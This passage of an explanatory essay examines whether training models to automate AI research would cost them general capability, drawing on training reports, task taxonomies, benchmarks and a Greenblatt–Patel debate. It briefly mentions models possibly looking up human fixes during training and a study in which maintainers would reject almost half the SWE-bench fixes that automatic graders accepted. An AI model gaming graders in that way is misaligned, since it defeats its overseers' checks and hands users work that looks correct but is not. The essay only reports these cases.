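# Would a model trained for recursive self-improvement lose general capability?

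## What the question is and how models come to be specialised

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. Some leading AI companies are openly working towards it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of an expert workshop, notes that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Developers pursue this goal by training models on the tasks that make up AI research, such as writing code and running experiments. The question is whether such training would reduce a model's general capability, meaning its competence across the whole range of cognitive work, including tasks it never practised. Effort that goes into AI research tasks does not go into law, medicine or accounting, so the model might become excellent at AI research but remain mediocre at law. Skill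 at research may also carry over to most other work, in which case the choice of training tasks would matter much less.

The argument for expecting such a loop goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

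Good's machine is general by definition, and its skill at design is one consequence of that generality. Developers today instead want a system that is very good at designing AI systems, and Good's argument has no bearing on whether such a system would also be good at everything else.

So far, AI does only part of the work of developing new AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, described the position in its November 2026 *Technical primer*. Inside AI companies, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This growing delegation is called AI research automation, and recursive self-improvement is the usual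 name for its end point, where no human needs to intervene.

Reports from inside the companies fit that description. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments that AI systems run. Owen concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do the whole job, based on early results from a test named InnovationEval.

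### How developers make a model

Models are trained in stages, and what they can learn differs from stage to stage. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), published by the chip maker NVIDIA, describes this process in unusual detail. The model has 550 billion parameters, and NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The company chose data for diversity in the first 15 trillion tokens and favoured quality in the last 5 trillion. Web text made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second. The rest included code, mathematics, Wikipedia, academic papers, legal texts and material in eleven languages other than English. Most of a model's breadth starts in pretraining because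 no later stage covers so many subjects.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model trains on carefully chosen text, usually 100 to 500 billion tokens, with extra science, mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this stage as preparation for later training, in which the model picks up habits such as checking its work, backtracking and splitting a problem into parts. The book cites OctoThinker, a study in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models, whose mid-training included a lot of reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama models, which had not had such training. The choice of mid-training data can therefore determine how much a model gains from later training.

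The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. NVIDIA's fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3 Ultra included about 3.5 million solutions to competitive programming problems and some 370,000 conversations in which an agent operates a computer through typed commands. It also included around 100,000 examples of writing, repairing and speeding up GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. These examples train the model in a real part of AI research. To create them, NVIDIA had language models write several candidate kernels for each task, discarded those that failed to compile or computed wrong numbers, timed the others and kept the fastest.

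Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with trial and error. The model practises in reinforcement learning environments, each with a task and an automatic score. In the main reinforcement learning stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model made 16 attempts at each task, and the training algorithm then adjusted the parameters to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. For software engineering, NVIDIA gave a specialised version of the model a code repository with a known fault. The model could take up to 200 turns to read files and issue commands before it submitted a repair. A program then ran tests that the model had not seen and gave a reward only if the repair passed them. NVIDIA also had to delete the repository's later history and block access to GitHub so that the model could not look up the human programmer's fix.

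A task is verifiable if someone can check the result easily and reliably. Code and mathematics have many such tasks. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent improvement in both to training on verifiable tasks, but doubts that the improvement extends to the other abilities a self-improving system would need. Legal advice and business plans are harder to score. Developers do train models on such work, but they need another way to score it. For example, NVIDIA trained one version of its model on office assignments that called for spreadsheets, reports and other files, and the standard was whether a human evaluator or a model acting as judge would accept the result.

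The order of the stages is fairly settled, though developers often repeat some of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model, was trained with a small round of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on the model's best outputs so far, then reinforcement learning again. This repetition matters for specialisation because if the first round of reinforcement learning is mostly code, the outputs available for the next round of fine-tuning will be mostly code too, unless the developer deliberately adds other material.

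### Where a developer can tilt the training

A developer can tilt a model at any of these stages. JetBrains, a company that makes tools for programmers, did it from pretraining onwards. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum2 Technical Report*, describe a model specialised in software engineering, which they trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens in three phases:

| Phase | Trillions of tokens | Web and general knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
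|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 | 70% | 23% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.79 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 23% | 59% | 18% |

Fine-tuning followed, and then reinforcement learning on mathematics and on code that the developers could run. The specialisation is strong but comes late, and over the whole of pretraining about a third of the tokens were code and well over half were web and general text. Even a model built for programmers began with broad training, and a training plan aimed at AI research would probably begin the same way.

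NVIDIA also tried shifting a model's training towards law. Its researchers took a version of a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, saved 14.9 trillion tokens into pretraining, and trained it on 100 billion more, with new legal datasets in the mix. This added less than 1% to the tokens it had been trained on. Its average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, since several of the datasets contain the kinds of question LegalBench asks. Still, the model had room to improve at law after almost 15 trillion tokens of general text, and a modest amount of targeted data was enough for some of that improvement. A developer who leaves such data out gives up the improvement, even though the model's legal score may not fall.

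Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to specialise a model in AI research, because the developer chooses every environment. In such an environment, the model might have to make a kernel faster or a training run cheaper, and the score would be the measured speed or cost. Companies have spent heavily on this stage. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That figure covers environments of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much would go to AI research.

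Some of the specialisation towards AI research may be unplanned. Researchers at AI companies know their own work best, and Toner and colleagues describe a "natural spillover" in which they develop and test models in ways that suit AI research. One workshop participant from a leading company was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments, far more than he could have made alone. Tools like these make practice tasks easier to produce, and the tasks that AI researchers can most easily specify and check are likely to come from their own field.

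Training on many subjects at once can also weaken the learning signal from each. NVIDIA found this when it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on many environments together, from office work to mathematics. As the number of environments grew, each subject made up only a small part of any batch. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models to use as teachers. The main model writes an answer, the teacher for that subject scores each token by the probability the teacher would have given it, and training moves the main model towards the teacher's probabilities. NVIDIA did this twice, training new teachers from the improved model in between.

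With this arrangement, a company may not have to choose between a narrow model and a broad one. It could train a specialist in AI research, keep it for internal use, and also add its skill to a general product. Training each specialist still takes computing power and staff time, so a company in a hurry might build the research specialist and put off the others.

### Three meanings of "at the expense of general capability"

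People who worry that AI research training comes at the expense of general capability can mean different things. They may mean damage, where the model becomes worse at some other skill than it was before the training. This is called forgetting, and it can happen because new training changes parameters that the old skill depended on. They may mean opportunity cost, where the skill is weaker than it would have been if the developer had spent the same resources on broad training. Or they may just mean that the model is much better at AI research than at other work.

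Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of AI research and 50 on a test of legal work, and its developer can run only one more round of training. The developer can train the model narrowly, on AI research alone, or broadly, on many kinds of work including law.

| Invented scores | AI research | Legal work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| After narrow training | 80 | 55 | 25 |
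| After broad training | 70 | 65 | 5 |

The model forgot nothing during narrow training. Its legal score rose by 5 points although it practised no law, which is an example of transfer, or improvement on tasks that were not in the training. But its legal score is 10 points lower than broad training would have made it, and the gap between its scores has grown from 10 points to 25. Whether narrow training helped or held back its legal work therefore depends on whether we compare the result with the model before training or with the broadly trained model.

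The 10 points have a simple structure. Broad training would have added 15 points to the legal score and narrow training added 5, so

opportunity cost = (65 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 15 − 5 = 10.

The legal skill given up is therefore the gain from direct practice minus the gain from transfer. If research training had also raised the legal score by 15 points, no legal skill would have been given up. If it had lowered the score to 45, the model would have ended 5 points below where it started and 20 points below what direct practice would have achieved. Broad training gives up 10 points of AI research, which may be the more painful loss for a company whose plan depends on automating research. The two scores average 67.5 under either kind of training, so a single capability index that weighted them equally would not show the difference.

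Unevenness is the easiest of these to observe, since anyone with access to a model can run two tests on it, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A score of 80 on one test and 55 on another does not necessarily mean that the model is better at the first kind of work, because the second test may be harder. If the gap is real and the weaker subject is law, for example, the developer may have neglected law, law may be difficult to learn from automatic scores, or the gap may go back to pretraining.

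### What the evidence has to answer

Researchers can check whether training on AI research damages a model's other skills by testing the model on work outside that training, both before and after. These experiments are fairly cheap, and if the tests are good, a fall in the scores is strong evidence of damage.

To measure how much breadth a model loses through narrow training, we have to compare it with a model that starts from the same point and receives the same resources but is trained broadly. A company rarely has reason to train its largest model twice, so the direct evidence will probably come from smaller ones. Released models can show that research skill and other skills rose together, but nobody can tell from them what a different training plan would have produced.

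An automated researcher might be able to supply the missing breadth later. If the narrowly trained model in the example were good enough to do its developer's research, it could gather legal data, write legal environments and train a successor that scores 75 on legal work. The 10-point loss would then be temporary. NVIDIA's experiment with legal data and the thousand environments from Toner and colleagues' participant make this more plausible, since both involve AI systems producing training material. But people chose the subject in each case, and someone still has to know what good legal work looks like when no test suite can check it. The length of the delay also matters, which is why some forecasters give separate dates for an AI that automates AI research and for one that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Whether an automated researcher could do this depends first on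 how much of that wider competence an AI must already have to do AI research at all.

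## What the work of AI research demands

A model that can do all of an AI researcher's job must have whatever breadth the job requires, even if its developer trained it for nothing else. If the job is mostly programming, the model could be quite narrow. If the job also requires long-range planning, working with other people and judgement in unfamiliar situations, a model that fully automates it would have to be closer to a general office worker.

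### The tasks and the time they take

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks and skills of about 1,000 occupations. Its closest entry to AI researcher is too vague to help much, since the first task listed, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore propose a list for AI research alone in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs and fixing them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the finished model available to its users.

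Denain and colleagues split a task in two whenever they thought AI might automate the halves at very different times. They then rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. The ratings are the authors' own judgement. The tasks come from the way people do research today, so AI systems might not need all of them. For instance, a human researcher writes a memo to summarise a project's results, but AI systems could skip this if they had another way to share what they learned.

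The best source on how researchers divide their time is an older one, Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, which interviewed eight researchers and engineers. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or on leading open-source models. The interviewees described a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the result, along with reading other people's work and talking to colleagues. Six stressed that planning and the choice of hypothesis matter enormously, yet these seemed to take up little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took far more. One interviewee had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single technique, and another estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if debugging includes everything after the code first fails.

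Owen sorted the tasks by how easily the interviewees thought AI could take them over:

| Prospects for automation in 2024 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Easier | Writing prototype code, debugging, monitoring training runs |
| Unclear | Planning experiments in detail, making systems more efficient, organising training across many machines |
| Harder | Choosing research directions, analysing results |

All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation. They seem to have been right that implementation would come first, but most underestimated the speed. Only two expected agents to implement experiments from a plain-language description within five years, but little more than two years later AISI described agents that write code and carry out experiments.

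One interviewee thought an AI that could implement well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. That would leave a person to do the other 40%, and Toner and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to describe what happens in such cases. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the tasks have to follow one another. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

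With *p* at 0.6, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5, however fast the AI becomes. So a model that is good only at engineering could more than double the pace of research and still be unable to replace the researcher. Toner and colleagues arrange the work as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then ideation, and strategy and leadership at the top. Full automation requires a model that can also do the work at the top, where breadth is most likely to matter.

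### Why full automation might require broad skills

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research is much less of a pure reasoning job than it looks. A researcher also needs agency, the ability to pursue a complicated goal for a long time without supervision. They need to keep a large project coherent in their head, work with images and screens as well as text, and coordinate with other people. Most ordinary jobs demand the same abilities at a lower level. Erdil and Barnett conclude that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's work, it will already have automated a large share of routine jobs. (They also have an economic argument, based on how little of past growth came from research.)

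To support the claim about skills, they went through the 14 tasks in the O\*NET entry for medical scientists and guessed whether each could be done with language, logic and mathematics alone, counting coding and report-writing as reasoning. They judged that six could, including writing journal articles and applying for grants, but those six included only one of the five most important tasks. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use and those that need someone physically present. Again they found that much of the work required more than reasoning.

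Medical science is an awkward comparison for AI research, because most of the eight tasks that failed involve handling something physical, such as toxic materials, tissue samples or electron microscopes, while an AI researcher works at a computer. Denain and colleagues found O\*NET OnLine's entry for *Computer and Information Research Scientists* too vague, but it is good enough for a rough check. None of its 15 tasks takes place in a wet laboratory, and only the upkeep of network hardware has an obvious physical side. The physical half of Erdil and Barnett's result therefore mostly does not apply to AI research.

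The half about working with people holds up better. Eight of the 15 tasks are mainly management or dealing with others:

- scheduling work
- meeting managers and vendors
- consulting users
- setting the organisation's goals
- evaluating work against standards
- directing departments
- staffing
- budgets

Programming ranks seventh among the occupation's skills, behind active listening and reading comprehension, and 69% of the workers surveyed have face-to-face discussions every day. But the entry covers about 40,000 people, many of whom have probably never trained a large model. A team of AI agents also wouldn't have the usual staffing decisions to make, though it would still have to divide up work and share results.

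AI research depends less on interpreting images than pathology does. Researchers often look at graphs, but an agent can read the numbers behind a graph and operate a computer through typed commands. Agency and long-term coherence are harder to do without. Denain and colleagues contrast fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and with no clear criterion for success. AI systems could be capable of the fine-tuning long before they could handle the coordination.

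Owen's interviewees provide better evidence for Erdil and Barnett's view than the medical scientists do. They named reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty as the obstacles to automation. None of these is specific to AI research. One interviewee imagined an agent that tests a new method and reports failure, leaving the researcher unsure whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. A lawyer would have the same problem if an agent searched for precedents and found none. Toner and colleagues give a similar list. They write that an automated researcher would probably have to complete tasks that take people months, learn new facts and skills on the job, and handle "messy" work, where the instructions are vague and success is hard to measure.

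How much the ability to do AI research implies about other jobs depends on what counts as AI research. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better hardware, and an AI that could run a chip factory would need chemistry, robotics and much else. Most talk of recursive self-improvement concerns software, which needs none of that. Even for software, the last step of Erdil and Barnett's argument is the weakest. A model that can run a six-month research project can sustain and organise work well enough for most office jobs, but it may lack specific knowledge, such as how a tax office treats a late return. Whether it would learn such things quickly is a separate dispute, about transfer.

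### How far a narrower system could get

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the same job very differently in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode. He thinks much of AI research is verifiable, suits small-scale practice and rewards patiently accumulating small gains. A developer can train a model directly on work like that.

In Greenblatt's main example, the model gets eight H100s, a type of AI chip, and has to train a network about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It can change the network's design, the training algorithm or the settings, and it scores better the sooner the network reaches a given level of accuracy. The developer can vary the exercise by asking for an image classifier or a video generator, or by suggesting an algorithm for the model to implement. Greenblatt thinks such work is in some ways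 even better suited to automatic training than mathematics is. A mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is, but a researcher who wants to train a network twice as fast can see when they are halfway there. Small improvements also tend to add up, so ten of them can be worth as much as one big one.

Debugging can be trained in the same way. Large training runs sometimes fail because of subtle faults that only a few very experienced people can find. Greenblatt suggests planting a subtle bug in a training recipe and rewarding the model for identifying it. The developer already knows the answer, and many such bugs also do damage in small runs, so these exercises are easy to grade and need little compute. If this works, a skill that looks like a veteran engineer's intuition can be trained through verifiable tasks.

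The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that small scored tasks would teach a model to find new ways of thinking about a problem. He mentions scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. Discovering them changed how companies train models, but it is hard to design an exercise that would reward such a discovery. Greenblatt answers that scaling laws are easy to explain and that deep insight matters less in machine learning than in mathematics. He says AI systems lack "taste about in-the-weeds experiments". He thinks researchers could probably have got interesting results in mathematics by training GPT-3 to reason step by step, years before anyone did, if they had worked out the details and scaled it up. His point about GPT-3 is fair, but an idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to think of.

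Greenblatt picks decisions about very large experiments as the least verifiable part of AI research. A company gets only a few attempts at full scale, so there are few examples to learn from and each mistake is expensive. He says people at OpenAI considered GPT-4.5, a big training run, "a bit of a bust". He suggests several ways to get more practice. Researchers could get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. They could keep their best models somewhat smaller so that they can train more of them, or test changes in short fine-tuning runs on a large model. The developer could also turn an AI system's successful real experiments into practice tasks for the system's next round of training. All this would help, but someone still has to decide what goes into the one big run, and Greenblatt is relying on skill from the smaller tasks to carry over to that decision.

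He also thinks these systems will be far better than people wherever feedback is quick and will roughly match them in the rest of research, so he doesn't expect a savant. His account of the job shows how a narrow training programme might succeed, but not how narrow the trained model would be.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects to the kind of task Greenblatt starts from. He argues that agents are good at lowering a single number, but the best researchers balance many measures at once and get many ideas to work together. He says more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at tasks outside that training. A model that scores better may also be no more useful to its users.

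Lambert's point suggests a reason for breadth that doesn't apply to laboratory science, which is that AI research is usually meant to produce a model that is good at everything. An automated researcher that can't recognise sound legal advice might not notice that its successor has become worse at giving it. But few human researchers are lawyers either, and they rely on tests that lawyers helped to write. An automated researcher could do the same, as long as someone keeps the tests up to date. A company that wanted its next model only for more AI research could leave out the legal tests.

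### What recent tests of research skill have found

Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for ideation, which includes proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) has since measured a good part of it. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one for every model, writes the code, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Models are scored on how efficiently they use computing power, so a model that reaches an expert's score with half the expert's computation has a multiplier of 2. On eight open-ended tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best human attempt at each, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. In 2024, Owen's interviewees had said that analysing results was among the harder things to automate.

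However, TasteVal gives the model its research problem and caps each attempt at 40 hours of H100 time. Greenblatt expects AI to do especially well under conditions close to these. Owen and Lynette Bye set a harder task in InnovationEval. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments and achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. These early results rest on a single paper, so they are limited evidence about invention in general. Still, they fit the idea that AI is now strong at working through a given problem and much weaker at coming up with a new method.

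Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, cover more of the job, with 45 tasks in ten areas of AI research and development. Their score is the share of the distance between a working baseline and a perfect result that the agent closes:

score = (agent's result − baseline) / (perfect result − baseline).

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points between the baseline and perfection, so it scores 71%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7% over all the tasks, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining. These scores measure progress toward perfection, not the share of a researcher's job that AI can do. Perfection can mean 100% accuracy or zero prediction error, and human experts would fall short of that too. This may partly explain the low pretraining scores, since nobody can predict the next word of ordinary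 text without error. Without human scores on the same tasks, it is hard to tell how far the models are from replacing a researcher.

### Skills shared with office work and skills peculiar to AI research

The parts of the job differ both in how much they resemble other office work and in how easily a developer can score them automatically. A rough sorting looks like this:

| Skill | Example in AI research | Shared with most office work? | Easy to score? |
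|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a loosely stated goal for months | Turning a research direction into a finished project | Yes | No |
| Absorbing a lot of unfamiliar material | Learning a codebase and its history of experiments | Yes | Partly |
| Working with others | Dividing up a project and sharing results | Yes | No |
| Programming and debugging | Implementing an experiment, finding a planted bug | Only with software jobs | Yes |
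| Making computation efficient | Speeding up a training run | No | Yes |
| Designing small experiments | Choosing the next test of a training method | Only with other research | Mostly |
| Deciding on very large experiments | Choosing what goes into the main training run | No | No |

The AI research skills that are easiest to score, such as programming and running small experiments, are mostly specialised. A company would begin with these, so it could automate much of the research with narrow training. To automate the rest, it would have to teach its models to handle long, vague projects. Like most skills that AI research shares with office work, this one is hard to score, and it would be useful in almost any office. Skill at planning very large experiments is the exception, because it is hard to practise but of little use elsewhere.

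The job's knowledge requirements are much more limited. For computer and information research scientists, O\*NET OnLine lists computers, mathematics, engineering, English, management, design and telecommunications, but not law, medicine or accounting. An AI could have everything on that list, and a good manager's persistence, and still know little about what happens in a courtroom or a hospital.

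A company may not need its models to cover the whole list. Besides research, Toner and colleagues mention raising money, hiring, renting hardware and managing offices as work that keeps an AI developer running. A handful of people could keep those duties, and perhaps choose the research direction too, while AI systems did nearly everything else. The models would then need less skill with people and less strategic judgement than if they replaced the whole staff, and the company would still get most of the speed it wanted, provided the people did not slow the AI systems down.

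## Arguments over whether research skill carries over to other work

A model that can do all of an AI researcher's work may still know little about courtrooms or hospitals. People who expect recursive self-improvement to lead quickly to AI that can do any job usually think such a model would soon close this gap, by learning other work quickly or building a successor that could. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues that AI systems will have to learn most work slowly, by doing it in the economy. Ryan Greenblatt expects much more skill to carry over, and defended that view in his August 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Reed and Greenblatt both argue mostly from analogies and from how current models behave.

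### Reed's case for learning through deployment

Reed reaches his conclusion in five steps:

1. Neither people nor AI models get good at most kinds of work without practice.
2. Models practise on data, and for most occupations AI companies have no record of the work itself.
3. A model that learns more from each example gains nothing where there are no examples.
4. Companies cannot simulate the missing practice, because they cannot score work they do not understand and because success often depends on what other people want, which nobody knows in advance.
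5. The missing data will therefore come from deployment, in which AI systems do real work for real customers.

As an alternative to the last step, he says an AI company could rebuild parts of the economy itself, for example by opening factories where workers wear cameras, but he thinks this would also be slow and expensive.

Reed bases the first step on how uneven models' abilities are. A model can outscore Stanford Law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law, which suggests to him that skill depends on the training data rather than on a single underlying ability. He also points to how companies build reinforcement learning environments. Mechanize, which sells them, has described each one as about a week's work by an engineer fixing a single failure in a leading model. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, draws a similar conclusion from the suppliers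 that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach would make little sense if a model that learns like a person were close.

But a company that wants to sell a better spreadsheet assistant this year would buy spreadsheet environments even if it expected to have a model that learns much better in three years. The purchases suggest that direct practice adds more skill than transfer does. We can't infer from them how much transfer adds, and the amount of capability a model forgoes through narrow training depends on the difference between the two.

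The second step, the most original part of the argument, is an analogy with chess. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess by playing against itself. If its developers had trained it on chess commentary instead, it would have learned to predict what a commentator writes after a bold sacrifice, and it might have produced a convincing newspaper column. But training would have rewarded it for sounding like a commentator rather than for winning. Reed thinks language models are in this position for most work. The internet has a great deal of advice on how to negotiate but very few records of negotiations that show what each side knew, what it offered and what happened next.

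Code is the big exception, because a public repository holds the program itself and often every change that led to it. Reed suggests imagining how well AI would code if the internet had never existed. He guesses that companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to reach today's level, and he thinks most occupations are still in that "no Internet" world.

The comparison fits some jobs better than others. Contracts, tax returns and court judgments are documents, much as programs are, and Reed makes an exception for some legal, marketing and communications work that an AI company can observe in its own offices. Commentary is also more useful than he suggests. Chess books contain moves and the reasons for them, and a beginner who has read a few needs fewer games to become decent. A model therefore has few records of a trial lawyer's work and even fewer of a diplomat's,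 but it still starts with some knowledge of both.

Reed's explanation of why simulation fails draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets use knowledge scattered among millions of people that no central planner could collect. A new restaurant's success depends on what people nearby will pay for, and they may not know that until they see the menu, so a simulator would have to invent their reactions. Reed compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium. He plans his strategy for weeks beforehand, but the other players' moves usually make the plan worthless within about five minutes.

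An isolated AI system would therefore improve on its tests without improving at the work. Reed named his essay after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. His main evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. According to a study he cites, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders had accepted. This is worrying because programming is supposed to be the easy case for automatic scoring. Still, they would have accepted the rest, so a high score was some evidence of useful work.

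### Greenblatt's fast-learning generalist

Greenblatt argues that a model trained for AI research could learn a new job quickly, though he doesn't expect it to start out knowing how to do it. In his debate with Patel, he used the example of an engineer at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The model would have had no practice at running TSMC's machines, but its developer could have trained it in a huge number of other environments, each with an unfamiliar situation, limited resources and lasting consequences for mistakes. To do well across all of them, the model would have to improve at the skills they have in common, which are working out what is going on and learning quickly from feedback.

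Suppose this model arrives at TSMC and a batch of chips has more faults than usual. It reads the machine logs, asks the engineers what changed, proposes a new setting and checks the next batch. Its training taught it how to narrow down a fault in an unfamiliar system, and it learns about these particular machines at the factory. Greenblatt compares this to a scaled-up form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its current input without any change to its parameters. But a wafer spends weeks in a factory before anyone can test the finished chips, so even a model that learns very fast would have to wait for some results.

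Greenblatt's best evidence comes from programming. He told Patel that a leading model can learn as much about a large, unfamiliar codebase in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks, although it then levels off and can't match someone who has worked on the code for two years. He said Anthropic's models of a year or two earlier could match perhaps a day of human learning. These are rough estimates, and they come from the kind of work companies have trained models on hardest. But they show a model learning the details of a project it never practised on, which is what the TSMC example requires.

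Greenblatt's second argument is that most occupations are "fundamentally pretty shallow", so a smart generalist with a few core skills can get started in them quickly. Patel objected that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a person who is good at picking up new fields would do a pretty good job after some time to train, talk to people and practise. By including practice, he partly concedes Reed's point. The two sides disagree about whether a good generalist needs weeks or years of practice.

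Greenblatt also points out that models have improved at work that is hard to verify, such as essay writing. He told Patel that it is difficult to name any such work at which models improved only slightly between GPT-4, from 2023, and Anthropic's Mythos, from 2026. He is probably right about the improvement, but transfer is only one possible cause. Over the same years, companies trained models on more and better text and paid specialists to teach models these skills.

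Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes how specific the training for each skill is. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples, write scoring guides and explain their reasoning. If a model writes good merger documents after this training, that does not show that skill at coding carries over to law.

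Greenblatt and Patel argued about how much the experts matter. Greenblatt thinks that if companies gave up the last two doublings of their expert data, it wouldn't make a huge difference. He thinks environments have improved mostly because companies know better what to build and have AI systems do much of the building, and he guesses that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil is about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He also cited a news report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize.

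These positions are more compatible than they sound, because Greenblatt is discussing a cut in the supply of expert data, while Patel is asking whether anyone could have made GPT-3.5 good at coding without any. For a company that trained only for AI research, Patel's question is the relevant one in law or medicine, because the company would have left out nearly all the expert training in those subjects, not just the latest part. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running an experiment to separate the effects of data and algorithms by training models with old methods on new data and with new methods on old data. Even that may not settle the matter, because much of the improvement in data comes from better filtering of web pages rather than from experts.

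Patel mainly doubts that skill at the training tasks would carry over to the jobs he cares about. He told Greenblatt that a model might become superb at long, checkable tasks and still fail when someone asks it to persuade the president, make Google more profitable or outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics. His reason, given in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, is that reinforcement learning needs tasks that are easy to repeat as well as easy to check. NVIDIA's model could attempt the same software repair 16 times from the same starting point, which is impossible with an election.

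Patel gives computer use as an example of a skill that is easy to check but hard to practise many times. Developers can easily tell whether an online order went through, but a thousand copies of a model can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page because Amazon would block them. Patel thinks this helps to explain why computer use improved more slowly than coding. Developers can get round the problem by building copies of popular websites, and AI systems that are good at coding could build those copies more cheaply. Skill at AI research would therefore help fairly directly with computer use. It would help much less with elections or lawsuits, where there is no website to copy and the result comes months later and has many possible causes.

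*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary on the debate, objects that Patel seems to think AI learns a task only from examples of that task, which is not true even of current models. A training set can't contain the negotiation a model will face tomorrow, for example, but it may contain thousands of cases of someone keeping track of promises, spotting a bluff or drafting a compromise. Broad training could prepare a model to negotiate if negotiating is mostly a new combination of such skills, but it won't be enough if negotiating depends on a feel for people that comes only from real negotiations.

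### Better learners and missing data

The usual answer to Reed is that models will learn to need less data. Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and models have far less of it than people. Patel calculates that a person hears and reads around 200 million words by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to around a million times as much.

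Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that size alone can't close a gap like this. He uses a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

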